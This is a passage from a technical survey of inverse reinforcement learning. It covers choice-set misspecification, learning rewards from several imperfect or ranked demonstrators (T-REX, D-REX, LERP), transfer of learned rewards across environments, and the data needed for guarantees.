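A learner can also draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible choice if it is mistaken about which options the demonstrator considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But the purchase gives no evidence of how the shopper would compare the two packets.

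Freedman and colleagues tested this on four grids with lava, where the robot had to learn how much a person disliked lava and long routes. The simulated person picked the best route from one set, but the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. Regret is measured against a robot that knows the person's real options, so it is negative if the mistake happens to help.

| Robot's assumed options compared with the real ones | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean regret |
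|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often didn't change the robot's policy. Swapping the real and assumed sets turns the case in the first row into the case in the second. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and each pair of real and assumed sets is as likely as its reverse.

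The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. In one example, the person has only two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. The robot assumes the person could also have taken several shorter routes with less lava, so it infers that they like lava and long journeys. The average of 2.06 is uncertain because it comes from only 24 cases and depends heavily on a few extreme ones, the largest of which is 24.7.

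In a more natural example, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava without ending at the goal. The resulting regret was 0.67 on a fifth grid.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options. If the assumed set includes everything the person could really do, it also includes the options they rightly rejected, so a sensible choice can't look like the worst one available. The fourth row of the table shows that this avoids the most extreme cases but doesn't remove the error.

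The learner may also misjudge what the demonstrator knew. A doctor might choose a treatment because of something they noticed at the bedside but didn't record, so the choice looks like a mistake to anyone who has only the records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If a small, medically plausible change is enough, missing information may explain the behaviour better than an unusual reward or a careless doctor.

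## Can several imperfect demonstrators together pin down the reward?

Several imperfect demonstrators can narrow down the reward if the learner has some information about how good each one is. This could be an upper bound on how far each one falls short of the best possible return, or a ranking from worst to best. The bounds rule out extreme rewards, but on their own they always leave some badly wrong rewards possible. A ranking can rule out many of these.

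### Weaker demonstrators beside an optimal one

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner observes one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones. For each weaker demonstrator, the learner knows an upper limit ξ on how far their return falls below the optimal return from every starting state. For example, a racing team might have recordings of professionals, test drivers and trainees.

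Their simplest case has two states. In the first, the optimal demonstrator takes action 1 and a weaker one takes action 2. In the second, both take the same action. The optimal demonstrator's choice shows that action 1's reward is at least as high as action 2's, and the limit on the weaker demonstrator's suboptimality shows that the difference is at most ξ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, action 1's reward is 0.8, and ξ is 0.1, then action 2's reward must be between 0.7 and 0.8. Without the weaker demonstrator, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

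In larger tasks, the limit applies to the penalties in the formula for the feasible reward set, which measure how bad the avoided actions are. The sum of these penalties, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the weaker demonstrator takes that action, can't exceed ξ. For instance, the robot that tosses a coin on the floor wanders a discounted 0.91 times on average. If the goal is worth 0.1 per step, this robot loses 0.082, so the penalty for wandering is at most 0.082/0.91 = 0.09. With only the optimal demonstrator, the penalty could be as high as 1.

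A weaker demonstrator is therefore most informative when they act differently from the optimal one but do nearly as well. Someone who acts identically adds no information. A demonstrator whose loss has a limit of 1/(1−γ) or more also adds none, because no policy can lose more than that.

All these limits are upper limits, so weaker demonstrators never force the learner to treat an avoided action as bad.

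### The cost in samples

In Poiani and colleagues' sampling model, the learner picks a state and action and receives one next state, plus one action from each demonstrator in that state. To estimate the feasible set to within ε with probability 1−δ, any method needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

S·A·(S + log(1/δ)) / (ε²(1−γ)²)

queries, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This is the cost of learning from the optimal demonstrator alone. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 400 million, ignoring constants.

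Weaker demonstrators who randomise can increase the number of queries needed. Let π_min be the smallest probability that any of them gives to an action they sometimes take, and let q be the largest ξ divided by π_min. If q is below 1, some tasks need at least on the order of q²·S·log(1/δ)/(ε²·π_min) queries. In the example, this exceeds the first figure only if π_min is below about one in 14,000, so the extra demonstrators hardly change the worst-case number of queries. However, each query requires an action from each of them.

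The simplest method, which samples every state and action equally often, is minimax optimal when q is at most 1, meaning that no other method can do better in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. This condition is strict, since a demonstrator whose rarest action has a probability of 5% can lose at most 0.05 in a task where returns can reach 10. Even the coin-tossing robot fails it when the goal is worth 1 per step, because it loses 0.82 and π_min is 0.5. When q is 10, the number of samples that guarantees success with uniform sampling is at least a hundred times the lower bound. Poiani and colleagues don't know whether a better method or a better analysis would close this gap.

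### Dropping the optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues (2026) assume that no demonstrator is optimal. For each demonstrator, the learner keeps every reward under which that demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than a declared amount. The joint feasible set is the intersection of these sets. The shortfall is regret multiplied by 1−γ, which makes it an average per step. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions.

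A new demonstrator can remove rewards from the joint set but never add any. They remove at least one exactly when their declared shortfall is smaller than their largest shortfall under the rewards still in the set. This is guaranteed if they spend a share α of their time on state-action pairs that nobody else visited and their declared shortfall is below α divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if they spend half their time on new pairs and 50 pairs have already been visited, a declared shortfall below 0.01 is enough.

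Kim and colleagues measure success by how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the worst reward in the joint set. Their first recovery theorem bounds this by

‖d − d\*‖₁ + ξ,

where d\* is the optimal occupancy measure, d is any weighted mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and ξ is the same mixture of their declared shortfalls. With the coin-tossing robot as the only demonstrator, the distance is 0.18 and the declared shortfall is 0.08, so the bound is 0.26. The actual worst case is 0.09. Under that reward wandering is better than walking, so even a fairly good demonstrator with a correctly declared shortfall doesn't settle which action is best.

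The shortfall of a mixture of demonstrators is the weighted average of their individual shortfalls, so the mixture can be near optimal only if at least one of them is.

The second theorem is meant to cover the case where every demonstrator performs poorly but together they cover the task. It uses a demonstrator whose gap from the optimal policy is already at the declared limit under a correct reward. If a wrong reward widens that gap, the demonstrator exceeds the limit, so the learner rejects the reward.

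Suppose a person starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and makes one choice, where the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Ana is right only in room 1 and Ben only in room 2, so each falls short by 0.5. The learner rejects a reward that swaps the two actions' values in room 1 alone, because Ana would then be wrong in both rooms and fall short by 1, which exceeds her limit of 0.5. Ben's limit rules out a swap in room 2 alone in the same way.

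But a reward that swaps the values in both rooms remains possible, because under it Ana and Ben are each still right in one room and fall short by 0.5. A program that maximises this reward takes the wrong action every time.

The same problem arises in nearly every task. Suppose a reward function rewards only an action that the optimal policy never takes. We can blend it with a constant reward until no policy falls short by more than the smallest declared shortfall. The blended reward is then consistent with every demonstrator's declared shortfall, yet the optimal policy falls short under it by the full smallest declared shortfall, provided that some policy can take the action at least that fraction of the time. Coverage therefore can't reduce the worst-case mismatch below the smallest declared shortfall.

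The second theorem doesn't contradict this, because its condition is almost never met. It requires the optimal policy to score higher than some demonstrator under every seriously wrong reward. If a reward is zero except for a positive value on an action the optimal policy avoids, the optimal policy scores zero, which is no higher than any demonstrator's score.

### What the experiments add

The learner still has to choose one reward from the joint set. Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, using 100 recorded runs per demonstrator and a declared shortfall of 0.1 for each. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, which no other demonstrator knew.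 The table gives the average shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

| Series | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | Joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

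The final figures of 0.002 and 0.043 are below the declared shortfall of 0.1. The joint set must still have contained rewards that were off by 0.1, since a program on this grid can walk to any square and stay there. Much of the result is therefore due to the rule for choosing a reward, which the recovery theorems don't cover.

In the language-model test, five simulated demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score responses and was tested on whether it scored a correct response above one with a single wrong tool name. It did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the joint set, because its baseline responses had "unknown" for every tool. These responses showed the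 learner which part of the demonstrations was bad.

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can keep a constant error in cases where their first theorem's bound is arbitrarily small. Maximum entropy can do so when one person picks the better of two actions 99% of the time and many others always pick the worse one. If the learner assigns β = 5 to the first person and β = 1 to the others, 13 bad demonstrators are enough to make the worse action look better by at least 0.5 out of a possible 1. The error comes from a wrong behavioural model, since no positive β describes someone who always picks the worse action. The bad demonstrators do not harm the joint set if their declared shortfall is 1, because they then exclude nothing from it.

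The counterexample for rankings is less convincing because it depends on leaving out some comparisons. One demonstrator takes the best action, two take a middling action and one takes the worst. The learner sees only that each of the first three ranks above the last. Two of these three comparisons involve the middling action, so the learner assigns all the reward to that action. Adding the two missing comparisons, which rank the best demonstrator above the middling ones, moves all the reward to the best action.

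### When the declared skill is too high

The recovery theorems assume that the declared shortfalls are large enough to keep the true reward in the joint set. Suppose someone declares a shortfall of 0.04 for the coin-tossing robot, whose true shortfall is 0.082. Under the rewards that remain in the set, walking is better than wandering by at most 0.44 per step. The true difference is 0.9, so the true reward is excluded. A robot that maximises one of the remaining rewards may still walk, but all of them undervalue what the demonstrator failed to do. If the declared shortfall is zero, walking and wandering must tie, as they did after a single slip under the optimal model.

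The learner gets no warning of this mistake. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every demonstrator optimal, so the joint set is never empty, however wrong the declarations are. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data and violations of the limits. The first check requires an independent measure of performance, which a learner without the true reward often lacks. Kim and colleagues don't test the problem in their experiments either, since they declared 0.1 for every demonstrator and didn't report the true shortfalls.

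Declaring too large a shortfall is safer, because it keeps the true reward, but it also keeps more wrong ones.

Knowing how much better one demonstrator is than another helps with both problems. The coin-tossing robot earns 0.82 more per step than one that always wanders. Together with the coin-tossing robot's correct shortfall, this difference fixes the advantage of walking at exactly 0.9, even though neither demonstrator is optimal. With the wrong shortfall of 0.04, no reward fits both values, which reveals the mistake.

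### Learning from rankings

People can often say which of two attempts was better without knowing by how much. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which trains a neural network to give higher-ranked recordings a higher total reward. It applies the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of short clips from the recordings, so a dozen recordings provide thousands of training examples.

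A strict ranking of the demonstrators rules out a reward that is the same for everything. It can also resolve the two-room example. Suppose Cara is wrong in both rooms and ranks below both Ana and Ben. Ana differs from Cara only in room 1, and Ben differs from her only in room 2, so the learner can infer the right action in each room and combine them into a policy that nobody demonstrated.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, comparisons between arbitrary runs narrow down the possible rewards strictly more than optimal demonstrations do. Optimal demonstrations don't determine which of two bad runs is better.

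The number of features affects how fast comparisons reduce the ambiguity. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculate that each random constraint halves the volume of possible rewards, so seven would remove 99%. But comparisons that all agree with one true reward become less informative as they accumulate. With two features, seven random comparisons leave an eighth of the volume on average.

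The same paper introduces D-REX, which produces its own rankings. It copies the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random action to the copy, and ranks the noisier runs lower. This assumes the demonstrator is better than random. The stubborn demonstrator who walks only 40% of the time violates this assumption, because adding noise improves the copy by moving it towards walking half the time. D-REX would then rank the runs in reverse and learn to wander.

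### When can the learner beat the demonstrator?

By the basic regret bound, the learned policy must beat any demonstrator who loses more than 2ε/(1−γ). The D-REX paper's condition for linear rewards is

demonstrator's regret > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1−γ),

where ε_Φ is the largest difference between the optimal and learned policies in the discounted total of any feature. (A perfect planner doesn't need this term.) With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the demonstrator must lose more than 2 even if ε_Φ is zero. A guarantee of improvement is therefore easiest to get for bad demonstrators.

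Huo, Wang and Xu, in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (2023), drop the restriction to linear rewards. They model a demonstrator as someone who misjudges each reward by a random amount. When these errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is approximately a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Their method, LERP, is guaranteed to beat the demonstrators if their regret exceeds

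2√2·R_max·√B/(1−γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and B is a term that shrinks as the learned policy becomes less random. With γ = 0.99, no one's regret can exceed 200·R_max, so B has to be below 0.00005 for the condition to hold at all. The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) makes this much harder to satisfy than the D-REX condition.

The analysis is more useful as a guide to training. D-REX uses only the order of two noise levels, while LERP also uses the distance between them. It divides the predicted difference in return by √(log η₁ − log η₂), where η₁ and η₂ are the higher and lower noise levels, so runs with similar noise need only a small difference in return. (The formula is undefined for a noise level of zero, which is one of the levels in the paper's robot tests.)

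### What the game and robot experiments showed

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs and differed between the two papers.

| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: learned policy | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
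| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

These scores are somewhat inflated because both papers report the best of three training runs, chosen by true score. Someone without access to the true reward couldn't pick the best run this way.

T-REX tolerated some errors in the rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it was fairly robust until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Paid workers who ranked videos of the Atari demonstrations were 63% to 88% accurate, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games using their rankings. It also learned from recordings by novice human players, and with correct rankings it beat the best of them in three of five games.

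LERP had the highest average return of the tested methods on ten of twelve tasks. It scored 2,809 on the hopping robot, compared with 1,541 for D-REX. D-REX did better on Q\*bert, and simple copying beat both on a four-legged robot. LERP also correctly ranked 82% of pairs with similar noise levels, compared with 76% for D-REX.

Beating the demonstrator doesn't show that the learner has found the true reward. On runs better than the demonstrations, LERP's learned return had a correlation of −0.62 with the true return for the hopping robot and −0.12 for a walking robot, yet its policies did best on both tasks. In Q\*bert, the T-REX policy repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown, and its learned reward also predicted scores poorly on better runs. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game. These policies happened to score well, but with such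 a reward, new behaviour could just as easily have scored badly, as it did in Hero.

### Estimating skill from the demonstrations

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that needs neither declared shortfalls nor rankings. It treats each demonstrator's data as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal steps, in unknown proportions that differ between people. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step. If some demonstrators are more skilled than others, steps typical of the more skilled ones are more likely to be optimal. The method alternates between scoring the steps and re-estimating each demonstrator's skill, then trains a policy with the scores as its reward.

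The labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" could be swapped and still explain the data equally well, much like the reversed reward for Ana and Ben. Pan and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by asking an expert about a few steps, and report that one question is enough. In simulated control tasks, their method beat the alternatives even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps were optimal, and did about as well as methods trained on the optimal steps alone.

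The scores are guaranteed to be correct only if the skill levels are right, and the method has to estimate those levels from the same data. The theory also assumes that all demonstrators draw their bad steps from one shared distribution, which isn't true of Ana and Ben, who make their mistakes in different rooms.

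## Does a learned reward still work in a different environment?

A learned reward that works perfectly in the environment where the demonstrations took place can be useless in an almost identical one. Observing the demonstrator in several environments can prevent this, but only if the behavior in those environments provides different information about the reward.

### A reward that works in one building

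In the robot's original building, walking always reaches the goal and γ = 0.9. Suppose the learner infers the reward in the last column:

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0 | −900 |
| Wandering | 0 | 0 |
| Each step at the goal | 1 | 101 |

The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, with Φ = −1,000 at the goal and 0 on the floor. They therefore rank all policies identically in this building, and no demonstration there could be evidence against the learned reward. Walking gives a reward of −900 and leads to later rewards worth 909, for the correct return of 9.

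The robot moves to a building where walking fails 1% of the time and leaves it on the floor. The learned reward still subtracts 900 for a failed walk but adds nothing. Under this reward, always walking has a return of −0.09 and wandering forever has a return of 0, so the robot wanders. Its regret is 8.99, the maximum possible.

Changing the discount factor can cause the same harm. In the original building with γ = 0.899, the rewards at the goal are worth 899 at the start, which is no longer enough to offset the penalty of 900.

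The failure in the second building depends on the learned reward giving −900 for walking. If it gave −900 for arriving at the goal instead, a failed walk would incur no penalty and the robot would still walk. But every walk in the demonstrations reached the goal, so we can't tell from them which version is right.

### What one environment leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their theorems allow the learner to know the demonstrator's whole policy, the correct behavioural model and both environments. (Their results on wrong discount factors and dynamics, in an earlier section, concerned learners with mistaken assumptions.) Even so, the learner can't be sure of finding an optimal policy in the new environment in either of these cases:

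- **New dynamics.** The next-state probabilities differ for at least one state and action, and redistributing rewards over next states doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour.
- **New discount factor.** The discount factor differs at all, potential shaping doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour, and in at least one state the choice of action affects what happens next.

All three standard models satisfy the conditions on behaviour. The worst-case error is also as large as possible, because for any policy the learner observes, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to the distance between two opposite rewards.

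These results rely on hidden terms large enough to outweigh everything we can learn from the demonstrations. If the robot's learned reward had to stay between −1 and 1, shaping could change the apparent value of a walk in the second building by at most 0.01, and the robot would still walk. We can therefore get around the impossibility results by limiting the size of the rewards or by gathering demonstrations in more than one environment.

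### Demonstrations from two environments

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study demonstrators who share a reward and a discount factor but act under different dynamics. The demonstrators also receive a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model. Each demonstrator's full policy determines the reward up to the shaping terms of that environment. If two environments have only constant shaping terms in common, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, and the recovered reward transfers to any dynamics.

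The robot's two buildings meet this condition, because the shaping has no effect on choices in the first but would make a demonstrator in the second less likely to walk. With limited data, however, meeting the condition may barely help. For example, a milder learned reward might give −9 for walking, 0 for wandering and 2 for each step at the goal. If demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the true and learned rewards both predict that they walk 71.1% of the time in the first building. In the second, the true reward predicts 71.1% and the learned reward predicts 70.9%. The learner would need well over 200,000 recorded choices for this gap to reach two standard errors.

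But in a third building, where walking fails 60% of the time, the error makes a robot with the learned reward wander forever and lose 7.8. If walking had failed half the time in the second building, the two rewards would have predicted walking 69% and 50% of the time, and a few dozen choices would have been enough to tell them apart.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the learned reward is the exact negative of the true one. There are two states, worth 1 and 0 per step. In the first environment, the next state is the worthless one 75% of the time, whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, this figure is 25%, except that one action in the worthless state raises it by a small amount β. The demonstrators have almost no influence over where they go, so their behaviour fits the reversed reward almost as well as the true one. In a new environment, the good state is permanent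 and a program in the other state can choose whether to enter it. A program with the reversed reward mostly stays out, and loses 4.81 on average over the two starting states. (The paper's formula for the new environment contains a misprint, but the figure of 4.81 matches this description.)

### Measuring how different two environments are

The transition probabilities in that example look very different, 75% against 25%, but demonstrations in the two environments leave nearly the same part of the reward undetermined. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore compare these undetermined parts. They treat each reward as a point with one coordinate for each state and action, so an environment's shaping terms form a flat subspace, such as a plane. Principal angles measure how far two such subspaces tilt from each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any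 direction in the other, and it is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and it is small when some other shaping term in one environment is almost a shaping term in the other.

The second angle is 0.05° when the robot's first building is paired with one where walking fails 1% of the time. It rises to 4.6° if walking fails half the time and to 55° if it always fails.

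Suppose each demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most e under the learned reward, and θ is the second principal angle. The main theorem bounds the loss in any new environment with the same discount factor by

e / (c·sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the task and the randomness bonus, and returns include the bonus. The proof has three steps:

1. A demonstrator who is nearly optimal under the learned reward shows that the reward error is close to a shaping term of that environment. This step needs the randomness bonus, because without it many other errors would also leave the behaviour unchanged.
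2. An error close to both subspaces must be close to their intersection, which contains only constants. The smaller the angle, the weaker this conclusion. In the same way, someone standing near two roads must be near the crossing, unless the roads are almost parallel.
3. Constants are harmless, and the loss is at most proportional to the square of the remaining error.

With c and e fixed, the bound for an angle of 0.05° is nearly 9,000 times the bound for 4.6°. The theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss, because 1/c can be enormous. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the published formula multiplies e by more than 10¹⁶ even at the best possible angle. Replacing the entropy bonus with one based on Tsallis entropy lowers this factor to somewhat more than 10¹⁰.

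In experiments on a windy grid of 36 squares, one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds during the demonstrations made the second angle larger, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls. The tests used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each demonstrator, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the method needed a lot of data.

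A second theorem covers demonstrations from a single environment. The loss in a new environment is at most a constant times the larger of two terms. One is proportional to e, and the other is D²·sin²(θ_max), where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the environments and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner considers. θ_max is small when the environments have similar dynamics, so a reward transfers to nearby environments if D is limited. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results because they place no limit on D.

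### A small habit can become a large loss

Both theorems also cover imperfect demonstrators. Suppose there are K demonstrators and, for every reward the learner considers, each demonstrator's return is within ε_mis of the return of a demonstrator who behaves as the model predicts. Then e in the bounds grows by 2K·ε_mis. More samples from the demonstrators or the environments can't reduce this term.

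Like the rest of e, this term is divided by sin²(θ/2), so a bias has a larger effect when the environments are similar. In the robot example, suppose a slight habit lowers the demonstrator's rate of walking in the second building from 71.1% to 70.9%. With unlimited data from both buildings, the learner then infers exactly the reward of −9, 0 and 2, up to a constant. The robot still behaves perfectly in both buildings, but in the third it wanders forever and loses the entire return.

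### From value errors to regret

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study reward transfer once the ambiguity has been removed. They assume that someone can specify the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, for example by stating the reward for one action. This rules out shaping, but a wrong value would reintroduce a shaping error. The learner has demonstrations from a source environment and recordings of state changes, without rewards, from a target environment. The two environments can differ in their dynamics, discount factor and temperature (the weight on the randomness bonus).

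The modular method learns the reward in the source environment, then plans with it in the target. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment affect the result, as does any error left by an imperfect reward fit, because the planner uses the fitted reward as if it were exact. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the effect of the leftover fitting error to first order but doesn't remove errors in the estimated dynamics. Hao and colleagues don't claim that coupling is always better, since it has to solve a larger estimation problem.

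For either method, they bound the regret in the target environment by the root-mean-square error in the estimated action values, multiplied by

B·√(|A|·κ) / ((1−γ)·τ·√p).

Here B is the largest action value, |A| is the number of actions, κ is the coverage coefficient of the best target policy, τ is the temperature, and p is the smallest probability that this policy gives to any action. B usually grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), as well, so the regret bound can grow with the square of the horizon. The bound grows only with the square root of κ, which is larger when coverage is poor.

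The temperature τ has a larger effect than it appears to from the formula, because p also shrinks as τ falls. If two actions differ in value by 1, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the multiplier by a factor of about 770, with everything else fixed. This increase comes partly from the proof, which converts value errors into errors in action probabilities. Singh and Yee's bound for a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value has no such term, but it requires a worst-case limit on the value error.

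Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The table shows results with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes.

| Temperature | Squared error in state values, modular | Squared error in state values, coupled | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
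| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Coupling removed about 90% of the squared value error but only 1% to 4% of the regret. It is clearly the better way to estimate how well patients will do in the new environment, but in this test it hardly improved the choice of treatment.

### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to obtain but the environment is easy to change, the learner can choose the environments in which it observes demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, presents a method for this setting that applies to rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

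The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where demonstrations should be most informative about the most uncertain parts of the reward. Demonstrations in an environment are informative about a part of the reward if changing that part would noticeably change how the demonstrator acts there.

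After this warm-up, the largest loss over the available environments is, ignoring logarithmic factors, at most of order

d\*·d_U/N.

N is the total number of demonstrations, d_U is the number of independent directions in which the available environments can reveal the reward, and d\* is a related dimension that also accounts for noise. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner kept cycling through the environments, their number would replace d_U in the bound.

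An environment outside the available set adds a second term, which measures how much behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, but a better set of environments can.

Villin and colleagues ran an experiment in random environments with 20 states and five actions. They used 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then tested what was learned on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100, for sets whose environments differed from one another evenly or unevenly.

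| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Learning a reward in a single environment did worse than copying actions there, even though transfer is supposed to be the main advantage of a reward. The advantage appeared only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Actively choosing among environments helped most when they differed unevenly. This goes beyond what the theory guarantees, because its bound improves on rotating through the environments only when there are more of them than directions to learn.

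In a second experiment with 100 small mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes with no solution. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal moves at random, which shows that all reachable squares are equally rewarding.

The warm-up made results worse in both experiments, although the theorem requires it. Under the published formula, the guarantee would require more than a hundred million warm-up rounds in the first experiment. The theorem therefore requires far more warm-up than the method needs, at least in small simulated environments where the behavioural model is exactly right.

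If the demonstrator is imperfect, the bounds also include the demonstrator's largest regret in any available environment. Unlike the corresponding term in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound, this term is not magnified by an angle. But the bounds require the reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour to be extremely close to the true one. With the settings from the experiments, the two can differ by at most about 0.000005, for a reward vector of length at most 1. A demonstrator who is 1% more random than the learner assumes would usually exceed this limit. For new environments, the order-of-magnitude notation also hides a factor for how much more a given reward error matters there than in the environments the learner has seen. This factor is large in the robot's third building.

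## How much data is needed before a learned reward can be used safely?

For small simulated tasks, published guarantees require anywhere from one demonstration to more than a quadrillion. Much of this range exists because the guarantees cover different goals. Doing about as well as the demonstrator takes far less data than finding every reward that could explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The guarantees that need the least data also depend most heavily on the learner having the right model of how the demonstrator behaves.

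### Working backwards from a tolerated loss

Suppose we can tolerate a regret of η. The basic bound limits regret to 2ε/(1−γ), so it is enough to get the worst-case reward error down to

ε = η(1−γ)/2.

Statistical errors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If ε = c/√n for some constant c, the number of samples we need is

n = c²/ε² = 4c²/(η²(1−γ)²).

Halving the tolerated regret therefore quadruples the data needed. The effect of the discount factor depends on whether η is an absolute amount or a share of the maximum possible return, which is 1/(1−γ) when the maximum reward is 1.

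| Tolerated regret | γ | Greatest return | Allowed reward error | Samples if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | 40,000 |
| 10% of the greatest return | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 10% of the greatest return | 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 400 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data needed by 100 if the tolerated loss is a fixed amount, but leaves it unchanged if the tolerated loss is a fixed percentage of the greatest possible return. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 only once, the tolerance must be a fixed amount, because 10% of the greatest possible return at γ = 0.99 is ten times the goal's reward.

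Setting c = 1 is optimistic. Suppose the learner could take noisy readings of the reward itself, each between 0 and 1, for 400 state-action pairs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded samples is likely to be from its true mean. It implies that about 1,900 readings per pair, or 770,000 in total, would put all 400 estimates within 0.05 of their true values with 95% confidence. Demonstrations are less informative than such readings because they show only choices. The constant c can also grow with the length of the task, in which case the amount of data needed rises with γ even when η is a share. The calculation also leaves out bias, which no amount of data removes.

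### Matching the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng's method does not need to learn the reward accurately. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its feature totals, where each total is the expected discounted sum of one feature. If a learned policy's feature totals are close to the demonstrator's, its return is also close, whatever the weights are.

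To fall short of the demonstrator by at most η with probability 1−δ, their algorithm needs at most

m = 2k/(η(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The proof has three steps:

1. Each feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with this many demonstrations, all k estimated totals are probably within η/(2√k) of the true ones.
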